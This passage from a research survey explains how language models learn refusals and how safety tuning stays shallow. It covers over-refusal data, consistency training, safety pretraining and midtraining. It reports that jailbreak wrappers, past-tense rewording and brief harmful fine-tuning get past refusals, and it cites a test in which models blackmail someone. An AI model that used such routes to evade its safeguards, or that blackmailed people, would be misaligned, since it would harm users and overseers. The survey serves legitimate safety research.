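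| Loosest versions | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

With α = 1, the model refused almost everything, which reveals little about what triggers refusals. The α = 0.2 results are more informative because the refusal rate fell as the requests became less like the harmful ones in the training data.

This suggests adding harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones. The researchers compared 248 harmless requests made from the triggers with about 22,000 general instructions from the public Alpaca set.

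| Test | Before training | With Alpaca | With trigger-matched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School mathematics problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| JailbreakBench harmless requests refused | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| SORRY-Bench harmful requests answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples did better with far less data, but the comparison probably exaggerates their advantage because the other model's training mix was badly balanced. That model refused 96% of school mathematics problems after seeing 22,000 ordinary instructions. When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead, the model trained with Alpaca refused none of those problems.

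Matched data still reduced over-refusal in that setting, from 67% to 18% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests, but harmful answers on SORRY-Bench rose from 8.2% to 25.3%. So some of the reduction came from the model refusing less often in general. The study labelled responses with a keyword rule. It used only the original wording of SORRY-Bench's requests, so it doesn't show whether matched examples help refusals hold when a user rewords a harmful request.

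### Training on reasons without stock refusals

A typical refusal in a training set begins with a stock phrase, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and then gives a reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested whether the stock phrase itself causes over-refusal. They trained four base models of 7 to 9 billion weights on 1,024 general instructions and 256 of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples. They kept the harmful requests the same and varied the form of the response.

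The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The two figures for harmful requests come from the AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct test sets. A response that explains why an act is dangerous and offers no help with it counts as a refusal, even without a stock refusal phrase.

| Safety responses in training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 2%, 2% | 39% |
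| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 2%, 4% | 44% |
| Stock refusal only | 3%, 2% | 48% |
| One of 15 refusal phrases, then reason | 2%, 2% | 55% |
| Reason, then stock refusal | 2%, 4% | 60% |
| Reason only | 2%, 6% | 71% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 4%, 5% | 80% |

Removing the stock phrase raised the share of harmless prompts answered from 39% to 71%. The polite opening lowered that share almost as much as the refusal did, although it has nothing to do with safety. This suggests that repetition causes much of the problem. If every safety response starts the same way, the model can get its first words right by spotting a risky word in the request. An opening that gives a specific reason, such as one about counterfeiting, is harder to predict without processing what the request is about.

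Kim and Kim removed parts of XSTest prompts and checked which removal most changed the model's first token. For the model trained on stock refusals and reasons, the part with the largest effect was an isolated risky word in 48 of 79 prompts. For the model trained only on reasons, it was a meaningful part of the request in 78 of 79.

They also added the stock phrase only to training responses for requests containing one chosen word. The model then answered fewer harmless prompts containing that word. For example, the share of "shoot" prompts it answered fell from 88% to 72% when "shoot" was the chosen word, but stayed at 88% or more when they chose another word. The result for "money" is less clear. The share answered fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% in each of the other four versions, so only six points, or three prompts out of 50, can be specific to that word.

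Training on reasons reduced over-refusal but did little to stop models from answering disguised harmful requests. Across four test sets with jailbreak-style prompts, the average harmful-answer rate was 20% after training on reasons alone and 21% after training on stock refusals with reasons. Rates on MaliciousInstruct also rose slightly, from 0% to 6% in Mistral 7B. A model that gets better at telling harmless from harmful requests in familiar wording won't necessarily get better at refusing harmful ones when the wording is unfamiliar.

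### Consistency training

The methods described so far give the model a target response for each wording. Consistency training instead takes the target from the model's own behaviour. If a model refuses a command but answers the same request as a question, its refusal of the command can serve as the target for the question.

In the simplest version, the model first writes a response y to a reference prompt x. Training then adjusts the weights to minimise

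−Σ log p(y | x′)

over the other versions x′ of the prompt. This makes the original response more probable for every version. Another method compares activations and trains the model to process each version as it processed the reference prompt. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) describes both.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied consistency training to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They surrounded harmful requests with jailbreak text, such as role-play instructions, and kept the cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the altered one. This left 830 to 1,330 training examples, depending on the model.

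Training on responses cut the harmful-answer rate on ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests, from 67.8% to 2.9%. The test used both jailbreaks from the training data and new ones. The next table averages the results over two harmful sets and two harmless ones.

| What the training matched | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |
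| Responses | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

Training the model to give matching responses protected it much better, but the model answered fewer harmless requests that looked harmful. Irpan and colleagues had not added examples to counter this, and they expect a better mix of training examples to help. With some training settings, safety improved less, but the drop in harmless requests answered was also smaller.

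Under consistency training, a model that answers the plain request would learn to answer every other version too, so the researchers filtered their examples. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* cites a 2026 study by Africa and Mani in which this kind of training made existing misbehaviour worse.

It is also hard to decide which prompts should get the same response. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* avoids this problem by changing only how a prompt is split into tokens, so the right response stays the same. The researchers prove that training on prompts split in new ways leaves the best achievable model unchanged, as long as the responses are split into tokens as usual.

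For each prompt, they drew eight random splits. A frozen copy of the model processed the normal version, and the model in training processed the others. The training then minimised

(d₀ + d₁ + d₂) / 3

where each d measures how far the trained model's predictions differ from the frozen copy's. The first, d₀, is for the normal split and keeps ordinary behaviour in place. The others are for the two random splits with the largest differences.

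The researchers tested OLMo 2 7B on 200 harmful requests kept out of training. For each trained model, they used an automated method to search for splits that would weaken its refusals.

| Training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% |
| Own responses, normal splits only | 32.5% | 10.2% |
| Ordinary instruction tuning, new splits | 2.0% | 23.5% |
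| Consistent predictions, new splits | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| Consistent activations, new splits | 3.8% | 6.4% |

In this experiment, ordinary tuning on the new splits reduced harmful answers as much as consistency training did, but it lowered accuracy on general tests more. It also led to more over-refusal, though the over-refusal rate comes from a single run and varies a lot between runs.

The training prompts had to include harmful requests, because making a model process text more consistently in general doesn't make its refusals consistent. After training on only harmless prompts, the model still answered 31.5% of harmful requests, even though its activations for different splits had become much more alike. Results were similar for a refusal probe trained on the original model's activations at the end of the template, where they mainly reflect refusal. Under attack, the probe correctly classified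 32% of harmful prompts in the original model, 33% after training on harmless prompts, and 92% after consistency training on both kinds.

The training also gave some protection against misspellings, which it hadn't included. When characters were randomly changed, the original model answered 19.5% of the harmful requests, while the models trained for consistency answered at most 1%. Training for consistent predictions made one attack, in which an algorithm appends a string to the request, more successful on two of three models. Matching activations at the end of the prompt made that attack less successful on all three, but lost the most accuracy on the two smaller ones.

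In the same study, reducing the number of different prompts weakened refusals in a Llama model trained for consistent predictions. Adding more ways of splitting the remaining prompts into tokens didn't restore them. By analogy, rewording a few harmful requests many times might be a poor substitute for collecting more of them, although the experiment didn't reword any prompts.

Neither study tested questions, conditionals or other changes in grammar. Researchers could extend the method to these by pairing each command with its other forms and using a model's refusal of the command as the target for them. But a person who asks a question about the past doesn't always want the same help as one who gives a command, and training a model to treat the two alike could make it refuse legitimate history questions. Researchers would first have to check the pairs, as Karne did for his softened requests,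 and add harmless examples in the same forms.

### Reasoning about written rules

A model that reasons before it answers could, in principle, restate a request in plain terms and compare it with a rule, so the grammar of the request would matter less. In 2024, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described a way to train models to do this, called deliberative alignment. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent version of the method.

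Beam first gives a model a safety policy and a request, and has it write several chains of reasoning, each with an answer. A judge model discards the chains whose answers help with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. Beam then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining examples, so the model has to produce the relevant principles itself.

The requests include direct harmful ones, jailbreaks, and harmless ones that look harmful. In each round, the developers search for prompts that make the current model fail and add them to the next round's data. Safety examples make up 1.6% of the final set for this stage. Because the method combines reasons with more varied prompts, a reader couldn't tell from a good result which of the two was responsible.

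Kim and Kim's experiment indirectly supports including reasons in training, since models trained on reasons that named the requested act refused the fewest harmless prompts. But the training had no effect that large on disguised harmful requests, and the models didn't reason before answering.

The clearest test on reworded requests is still the study that put requests to OpenAI's o1 models in the past tense. The o1 models, though trained to reason about usage policies, answered about as many of the requests as GPT-4o mini did. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that separating the reasoning from the answer can work like a filter on the output, which may be why many of the answers were only generic.

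The models often identified the risk but then misjudged what the past tense changed. Training on more examples of harmful wording might not correct that. The written rules would also have to make clear that answering a historical question can give the same usable help as following a command, and the training would need to include some historical questions to refuse and some to answer. The o1 results are two years old, and newer reasoning models may handle such questions much better, but their developers' system cards don't include the paired wordings needed to check this.

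## How base models respond to harmful requests

A base model continues text, so its response to a harmful request depends on what kind of document the prompt seems to come from and who seems to be speaking. Suppose a prompt labels its speakers as a user and an assistant, and the user asks for a fake doctor's note. A refusal is a likely next line, because assistants often refuse such requests. If the prompt is instead a scene from a crime novel in which a villain tells his helper to forge the note, the model will probably write that the helper obeys.

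The probability of a refusal is an average over the kinds of document the prompt could belong to:

p(refusal | prompt) = Σ p(d | prompt) × p(refusal | prompt, d)

Here d is a kind of document. Suppose assistants refuse a certain request in 80% of chat logs, and helpers refuse it in 5% of crime novels. If the prompt is equally likely to come from either, the model should refuse 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 5% = 42.5% of the time. If a few extra words raise the probability of a chat log to 90%, the refusal rate rises to 72.5%. A model need not do this calculation explicitly, but a good predictor of text would behave roughly as if it did.

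### How often base models refuse

In 2024 researchers commonly assumed that models learn to refuse only after pretraining. Arditi and colleagues wrote that base models "do not refuse harmful requests". Later that year, Kissane and colleagues tested this on JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests. Three base models refused 48% of them on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions.

The three base models were Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. The researchers took each model's most probable response and identified refusals by keywords in its opening words. They warned against relying on the exact rates, since small changes to a prompt can greatly change what a base model writes. Each model also got a different prompt. Qwen could handle its chat version's template, but Gemma mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense when given its own, so the researchers altered it. For LLaMA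 1, they left out the usual system prompt because its description of an assistant might have shown the model how to behave.

Describing the conversation at the start of a prompt can make a base model refuse far more often. In a follow-up check, the base model Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers as a user and an assistant. It refused 100% when the prompt began by describing a chat between a curious user and an AI assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers. The description doesn't mention harm, safety or refusal, but it seems to have been enough to suggest a speaker who refuses such requests. However, the check included no refusal rate for harmless requests, and Pythia often wrote nonsense, so part of the 100% may reflect a tendency to refuse almost any request.

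In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested the base version of Olmo 3 7B on both harmful and harmless requests from XSTest, with plain speaker labels and no description of the assistant. The model responded to each prompt eight times, and WildGuard labelled the responses. Olmo refused 56.3% of the harmful prompts and 5.5% of the harmless ones that resemble them. For example, it refused a question about how to commit a massacre all eight times, but never refused one about how to kill a Python process (a running program).

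The gap of about 50 points is better evidence than the 48% average that this base model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, because a confused model would refuse harmless prompts too. The model often refuses the harmful ones, though much less reliably than a developer would want from an assistant.

### Refusing on principle and claiming inability

People turn down requests because they object to them or because they don't know how to help, and base models imitate both kinds of refusal. LLaMA 1's refusals were often short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. LLaMA 1 also frequently responded that it didn't understand a request or couldn't do it. Kissane and colleagues call these responses "incompetent refusals". Pythia also produced many of them when the prompt described a polite assistant.

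Claims of inability and objections to the request both count as refusals. In a model capable enough to answer, claims of inability may disappear, but objections can remain.

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) gives an extreme example from Hausa, a West African language. Before the study's own tuning, the model refused all 500 harmful prompts, but an automatic judge rated 96.2% of the refusals as low quality and 0.4% as high quality. The model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts. The researchers conclude that it looked safe mainly because it could barely write Hausa, much as Mistral 7B gave few harmful answers in Malayalam.

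### Why other studies find so many harmful answers

Results from the same year seem to contradict the 48% figure. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two base models the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI. Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them and Gemma 7B to 85.4%, as judged by GPT-4.

| Base model | Harmful requests | Scoring method | Refused | Harmful answers |
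|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B | 100 from JailbreakBench | Opening phrases | 48% | Not measured |
| Llama-2 7B | 330 from HEx-PHI | GPT-4 | At most about 31% | 68.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 330 from HEx-PHI | GPT-4 | At most about 15% | 85.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 200 from XSTest | WildGuard | 56.3% | 27.3% |

The upper limits on refusals in the second and third rows are calculated from the harmful-answer rates, because a response that gives harmful help can't also be a refusal. These limits are too low for differences in scoring alone to explain why the results disagree, unless many responses that opened with an apology went on to help. The results also come from different generations of models (Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 9B, LLaMA 1 and Llama-2) and from different requests and prompt formats. Changing only the prompt moved Pythia's rate by 87 points. These figures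 therefore don't support a single refusal rate for base models in general.

The two Olmo rates don't add up to 100%, because the model neither refused nor gave a harmful answer in about 16% of its responses to harmful prompts. The 27.3% rate overstates how often the model gave useful help, because WildGuard's harmful label covers some responses that only repeated the request or began to comply.

Base models can fail to help in several ways without refusing. *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes models that repeated the question, added more questions, or gave background information instead of an answer. The researchers put 240 harmful questions directly to five base models with 7 to 70 billion weights, and GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 5. Average scores ranged from 3.05 to 3.93 for relevance,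 but only from 1.52 to 2.18 for technical detail. The largest Llama-2 model scored slightly lower for detail than the smallest. The study also found that examples in the prompt can make base models easier to use for harm.

Poor answers are unreliable protection, and newer base models have less of it. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, tested the base versions of three Qwen3 models. Between the 1.7B and 8B models, the average score on seven tests of general ability rose from 29.8% to 70.3%, while the rate of harmful answers, averaged over seven safety test sets that include jailbreaks, fell from 30.4% to 25.4%. Inability therefore can't be the main reason the 8B model didn't give more harmful answers.

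### Where the refusals come from

There are four plausible sources of refusals in a base model:

- ChatGPT and similar assistants have refused many requests, and people have posted the results online, where developers collect training data.
- Developers filter harmful text out of the data, which could leave refusals as a larger share of the responses to harmful requests.
- Some developers add instruction data before releasing what they call a base model.
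- People refuse one another's requests in ordinary writing.

The last explanation doesn't involve AI companies. People on forums commonly reply "Sorry, I can't help with that," often because they don't know the answer.

LLaMA 1 is the best test of whether a base model needs chatbot text in its training data to learn to refuse. Its developers collected all of its web data before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Most of the small remainder came from code, books and other sources unlikely to contain chatbot refusals. The model still refused about half of the harmful requests, so a base model doesn't need ChatGPT's output to learn some form of refusal.

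This result is weaker evidence about refusal on principle, because LLaMA 1 often claimed to be unable to help, and a rule that looks for opening apologies would count many such responses as refusals. Its refusals also sounded unlike those of Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, which resembled a chat model's. We would expect that difference if the newer models had learned their style from chatbot text, but Kissane and colleagues note that LLaMA 1's lower capability could explain it instead.

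Pythia was also trained on text from before ChatGPT, since its dataset, the Pile, dates from 2020. When prompted with plain speaker labels, it refused 13% of requests, far fewer than LLaMA 1. Training on ordinary human text can therefore lead to very different refusal rates, depending on the model and the prompt.

For Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, the other explanations are hard to separate. Qwen's developers reported training the next version, Qwen2, partly on instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models. They said they had also added instruction data to previous models, which would explain why the Qwen 1.5 base model handled a chat template so easily. Gemma 2's developers reported filtering the pretraining data to make unsafe output less likely. Critics of the 2024 result argued that such models are far from pure predictors of internet text. Kissane and colleagues accepted this as a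 limitation.

Olmo 3's training data are public, so researchers can examine them directly. Wang, Dravid and colleagues collected 1,800 documents with paragraphs that begin with "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". They found such documents in both the pretraining data and the more selective data used at the end of pretraining. The later data also include long solutions written by other companies' models, so this base model was certainly trained on some text from assistants. Its refusal of the massacre question reads like a chatbot's, with an apology followed by an offer to help with information.

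Finding this text in the data doesn't show that it caused the refusals. "I'm sorry" also begins many paragraphs that people wrote, and 1,800 is the number of documents the researchers collected, not the total in the data. To test whether the text caused the refusals, someone would have to remove it from the data and retrain the model.

The same researchers ran a similar experiment on mathematics. Olmo 3 solves more problems when its response begins with "Okay", the word that opens most of the model-written solutions in its later training data. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and retrained the model from an earlier point. When its responses began with "Chicken", the retrained model solved 37.2% of problems, up from 2.4% without the edit. The experiment shows that a base model can learn a behaviour from a specific pattern in its data.

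It also suggests that such a behaviour would be hard to remove. "Okay" kept its effect after the researchers deleted it from the later data, probably because the model had learned the association earlier in pretraining. Researchers studying refusals might therefore have to edit the whole pretraining set, which would cost much more.

Base models probably learn to refuse from both human writing and chatbot text. Human writing seems to be enough to produce blunt refusals and claims of inability. Chatbot text probably explains the polished wording of newer base models' refusals, and perhaps some of their ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The evidence that chatbot text has these effects is moderate at best, because it comes from comparing models that differ in many other ways.

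### Putting safety into pretraining

Base models may pick up refusals by accident, but a developer could also deliberately teach them to refuse. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Safety Pretraining* with models of 1.7 billion weights. They first scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), partly with a classifier trained on 10,000 examples that GPT-4 had labelled.

They had another model rewrite moderately harmful text so that it explained the harm. For example, the caption of an old postcard showing a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racist violence to a child. This produced about 100 billion tokens. They turned the most harmful texts, which scored 4 or 5, into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other refuses and explains why. They then turned those dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.

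In the dialogues, the researchers often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or occupations such as student and teacher. They did this for variety, but it also addresses a weakness of ordinary base models, whose refusals depend on the speaker. A model trained on refusals by many kinds of people should be less likely to refuse only when writing as an assistant. The study did not test this effect separately.

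Finally, they inserted a special warning token at random points in unsafe text, adding 5% to its length. The model learns to predict the token near harmful content. Software can then steer the model away from continuations that make the token likely.

The researchers compared this model with one pretrained on the ordinary data. They then gave both models the same instruction tuning, which included safety examples, and further training on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

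| Stage | Harmful answers, ordinary pretraining | Harmful answers, safety pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 11% |
| After safety tuning | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| After training on mathematics | 38.8% | 8.4% |

The mathematics training, which contained nothing harmful, undid most of the effect of safety tuning in the ordinary model but little of it in the model with altered pretraining. Tests run after safety tuning but before the mathematics training would not have shown that the changes to pretraining made a difference. The first row isn't directly comparable with the rest because the researchers had rewritten the requests as unfinished text for the base models.

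They also added the changes one at a time and measured harmful answers after the mathematics training.

| Pretraining data | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |

Adding the warning tokens brought the rate down to about 8%. Using them only during instruction tuning left it at about 30%.

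Surprisingly, the model trained on the safest text gave more harmful answers than the one trained on ordinary text. Maini and colleagues suggest that it never learned how to respond to harmful material. The difference is only five points, so it is stronger evidence that filtering didn't help than that it did damage. The result also counts against filtering as the main reason that base models such as Gemma 2 refuse, although the experiment measured harmful answers after tuning, not refusals in the base model.

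The paper is less clear about over-refusal. Its introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness, but the results section reports no such loss on 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics. The models are also small, and mathematics training is a mild test of the protection's durability, much easier to withstand than abliteration.

### Teaching a model its rules before tuning

Pretraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so several groups in 2026 tried adding a stage, called midtraining, between pretraining and tuning. In the version most relevant to refusal, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues had each Qwen3 base model generate its own training data from about 185,000 harmful and harmless prompts.

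For each prompt, the model received a reference answer and a label marking the prompt as safe or unsafe. It wrote a short document on the aim of the request, the relevant facts, the possible consequences and the best way to respond, then wrote its reasoning and an answer. A larger model checked the results, and the base model trained on those that passed, about 200 million tokens. Mathematics problems and requests for stolen passwords went through the same steps.

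The table gives harmful-answer rates before and after a further round of tuning on general tasks with no safety examples.

| Model | Base | Base, then general tuning | Midtrained | Midtrained, then general tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 30.4% | 26.3% | 8.4% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 34.1% | 13.6% | 6.6% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 25.4% | 11.6% | 4.9% | 5.1% |

Midtraining made all three models much safer, and they kept most of the improvement. Their general ability scores also rose, so they hadn't simply become worse at answering. When midtraining used only harmful prompts, the 4B model stopped giving harmful answers altogether but refused far more harmless requests. A mix with 25% harmful prompts gave the best balance.

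General tuning alone cut the 4B model's rate from 34.1% to 13.6%. The model had written the tuning examples itself, using the same kind of reasoning as in midtraining, which may have helped lower the rate. When the examples came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead, the rate was 29.1%. Some of the apparent durability of midtraining in the second column could therefore depend on the tuning data used afterward.

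Zhao, Jiang and colleagues also trained the Qwen3 models on data from *Safety Pretraining* before general tuning, and these models gave harmful answers to between 15.9% and 37.1% of requests. This isn't a fair test of the original method, which uses the data throughout pretraining rather than adding it to a finished base model.

Whether a midtrained model is still a base model is also debatable, because much of its new data consists of prompts and answers in a chat template, including refusals, which makes midtraining resemble safety tuning. But the timing and method still seem to matter. The 4B model gave harmful answers to 22.8% of requests after ordinary instruction tuning on the reasoning data, compared with 7.5% after midtraining on the same data.

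Other studies train models on documents that describe how an AI should behave, rather than on conversations. They test for other kinds of misbehaviour, so their results are only indirect evidence about refusal. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion weights. A score for misaligned behaviour fell from 45% to 9%, and later tuning weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

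OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a less encouraging result. The company trained a model similar in size to its o4-mini on about 340 million tokens from Tice and colleagues' set, then trained it to reason. One version was trained on stories of AI systems behaving well and another on stories of them behaving badly. The two versions differed in the expected direction on multiple-choice questions similar to the stories, but the difference mostly disappeared on more realistic conversations and tasks.

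Anthropic had more success with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a base model on stories about admirable AI systems and on texts about the company's constitution, which states how its model Claude should behave. In a fictional test where a model could blackmail someone, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the gains lasted through reinforcement learning.

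Their work also suggests that which speaker the model portrays still matters after tuning. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers think that where safety training has gaps, the model falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect from an AI in a dramatic story. They used stories to try to change that expectation.

For refusal, it matters whether a rule learned from documents carries over to cases that tuning never demonstrates, such as a harmful request in unfamiliar wording. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined this with an invented task in which a model assigns crews to trading ships. Midtraining documents taught the model to follow a charter of rules instead of choosing the cheapest crew. The tuning examples were ambiguous because both policies led to the same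 choice.

When the two policies later disagreed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 tuning examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it still endorsed the rules in conversation about as often as before.

In another version, the tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's rules and left out two. The largest model followed the omitted rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not been given the charter, so the documents helped, but not reliably. Assigning crews is very different from refusing harmful requests, and companies may have better methods than the public ones. Still, a developer who relied on written rules to cover every rewording would be taking a risk, especially if even a few answers in the tuning data broke the rules.

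Some base models already refuse half of the harmful requests they receive, and the right pretraining data can cut harmful answers to a quarter of the usual rate. But whoever writes the prompt chooses the document and the speaker that the model will imitate. Refusals that depend on the model expecting a polite assistant therefore give little protection against someone whose prompt doesn't describe one.

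## What safety tuning changes in a base model

Base models refuse some harmful requests, and safety tuning makes them refuse far more. A common explanation is that tuning changes little beyond how a model starts its response. The argument goes as follows:

1. A base model has already learned harmful knowledge from its training data.
2. Tuning leaves that knowledge in place.
3. Tuning mainly makes the model more likely to start its response with a refusal.
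4. Anything that makes such a start less likely therefore uncovers the base model's behaviour.

The evidence supports most of this argument for the models that researchers have tested. The argument explains why a model that starts to answer a harmful request usually finishes, but not why rewording the request makes it start, so failures under paraphrase are partly a separate weakness.

### Knowledge that survives tuning

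The base versions of Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B gave harmful answers to most of the 330 requests in HEx-PHI, so they must have learned some harmful material in pretraining. The judge rated how harmful the answers were but not whether they would work, so the results don't show how much the models had learned.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* argues that safety training only changes how often a model uses abilities it already has. However, its evidence comes from research into reasoning, not tests of hazardous knowledge.

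Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested whether tuning changes where a model stores facts. They gave a model a true statement, such as one placing Paris in France, and a false one that named a different city. They then copied the activation at one layer and token from the true statement into the false one, and measured how far this shifted the model's output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". They repeated the test at every layer and token to map where the fact affects the output.

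For Llama-3.1 8B, the base model's map correlated with the maps of two tuned versions at about 0.98 or above on all seven sets of statements. Mistral 7B gave similar results, though some correlations were slightly lower. One correlation was close to zero, but that tuned model called most of the false statements true, so the test couldn't locate anything.

These were ordinary facts about cities, numbers and Spanish words. Safety tuning targets hazardous topics, so it might affect facts about those differently. The researchers also set all values in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps, which somewhat exaggerates the agreement. Some individual values still differed by up to half the scale.

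Copying activations from the base model into a tuned model nearly always worked, but copying activations from the tuned model into the base model often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that tuned models keep the base model's representations of facts and add new ones.

Undoing safety tuning gives better evidence of whether the tuning removed harmful knowledge. Qi and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama-2 7B on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. After only six updates to the weights, its harmful-answer rate on 330 varied requests rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. Six updates could hardly teach a model what it needs to answer so many different requests, so most of that knowledge must have survived safety tuning.

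### Starting a base model's answer with a refusal

Qi and colleagues (2024) also made base models start their answers with a refusal phrase and then continue freely. The table gives the share of harmful requests that got harmful answers.

| Opening words | Llama-2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
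| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The tuned versions gave harmful answers to 0% and 2.1% of requests without being given a refusal to continue from. Starting the base models' responses with "I apologize, but I cannot" therefore closed nearly the whole gap between the base and tuned models. A base model's training text contains many refusals, and help rarely follows those words. The tuned models rely on the same kind of opening. Llama-2's chat version started 96.1% of its responses to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

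The experiment shows that tuning could work just by making refusal phrases more likely. But in the experiment, the model doesn't have to determine whether to refuse. The same five words would probably stop a base model from helping with a cake recipe. A tuned model has to determine which requests call for those words, and rewording disrupts that step.

### Where tuned and base models differ

To find out whether tuning really does work this way, the researchers compared the models' predictions token by token. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

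KL(p, q) = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

Here p(v) is the probability that the tuned model gives to v as the next token, q(v) is the base model's probability, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Both models are given the same request and the same response so far.

Suppose a response can start only with "Sorry" or "Sure". If the tuned model gives these words probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the base model gives them 30% and 70%, the KL divergence of the tuned model from the base model is 0.9 × ln 3 + 0.1 × ln(1/7), or about 0.79. If, later in the response, the tuned model gives two possible words 60% and 40%, and the base model gives them 50% each, the divergence is only about 0.02.

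Qi and colleagues measured how much the tuned and base models' predictions diverged at each token of harmful answers to the 330 requests. In both the Llama and Gemma pairs, the divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. They call this pattern shallow safety alignment. Once a harmful answer has started, the tuned model predicts the rest much as the base model would.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a newer model, Llama-3.1 8B, where the divergence falls from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 within 20 tokens. The drop is large, but tuning still affects the later tokens.

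Some of the drop may also be unrelated to safety, because any two competent models should agree more as a response gets longer and gives them more text to predict from. The same researchers counted tokens that the base model favoured more than the tuned model did. Over the course of a response, the count fell from about 45 to 35 for harmful prompts, but also from about 30 to 25 for harmless ones.

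### Why training rewards the shortcut

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If these are 0.5 and 0.9, the answer has a probability of 0.45. Safety tuning can cut this to 0.0009 by lowering the first probability to 0.001 without changing the second.

Ordinary safety training does nothing to prevent a model from continuing a harmful answer once it has started one. The example refusals that people write don't begin with part of a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalises it for continuing one.

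Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add that the later words of a refusal contribute little to training. Training raises a token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. The increase is therefore large for an opening "I cannot" with a probability of 5% (0.95) and small for a later word with a probability of 95% (0.05). They prove that shallow alignment follows if the base model is nearly certain of the later words. However, the probabilities they measured in two Llama models levelled off at around 0.5. At that level, a later word would still get about half the maximum increase, so this explains why training affects later words less, but not why it would have no effect on them.

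*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) considers training that minimises expected harm while keeping the model close to the base model. It proves that the training signal at each token depends on how much the choice of that token changes the expected harm of the whole response, given the tokens so far. If "I can't" lowers the expected harm to 0.01 and "Sure" raises it to 0.95, the first words get a strong signal. If later tokens don't change the expected harm, they get no signal. More data or longer training wouldn't help, because the objective itself provides no signal for those tokens.

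The proof holds only if a model that begins a harmful answer with "Sure" never stops partway through. If it sometimes stops, its later tokens affect the harm, and training can reinforce them. Standard training may therefore keep a shallow model shallow while still allowing a model that already stops partway to keep doing so.

Bach and colleagues instead attribute refusal's dependence on the first few tokens to training signals that weaken over a long response. All of these accounts predict this dependence, so observing it can't show which account is right.

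### Changing or protecting the first words

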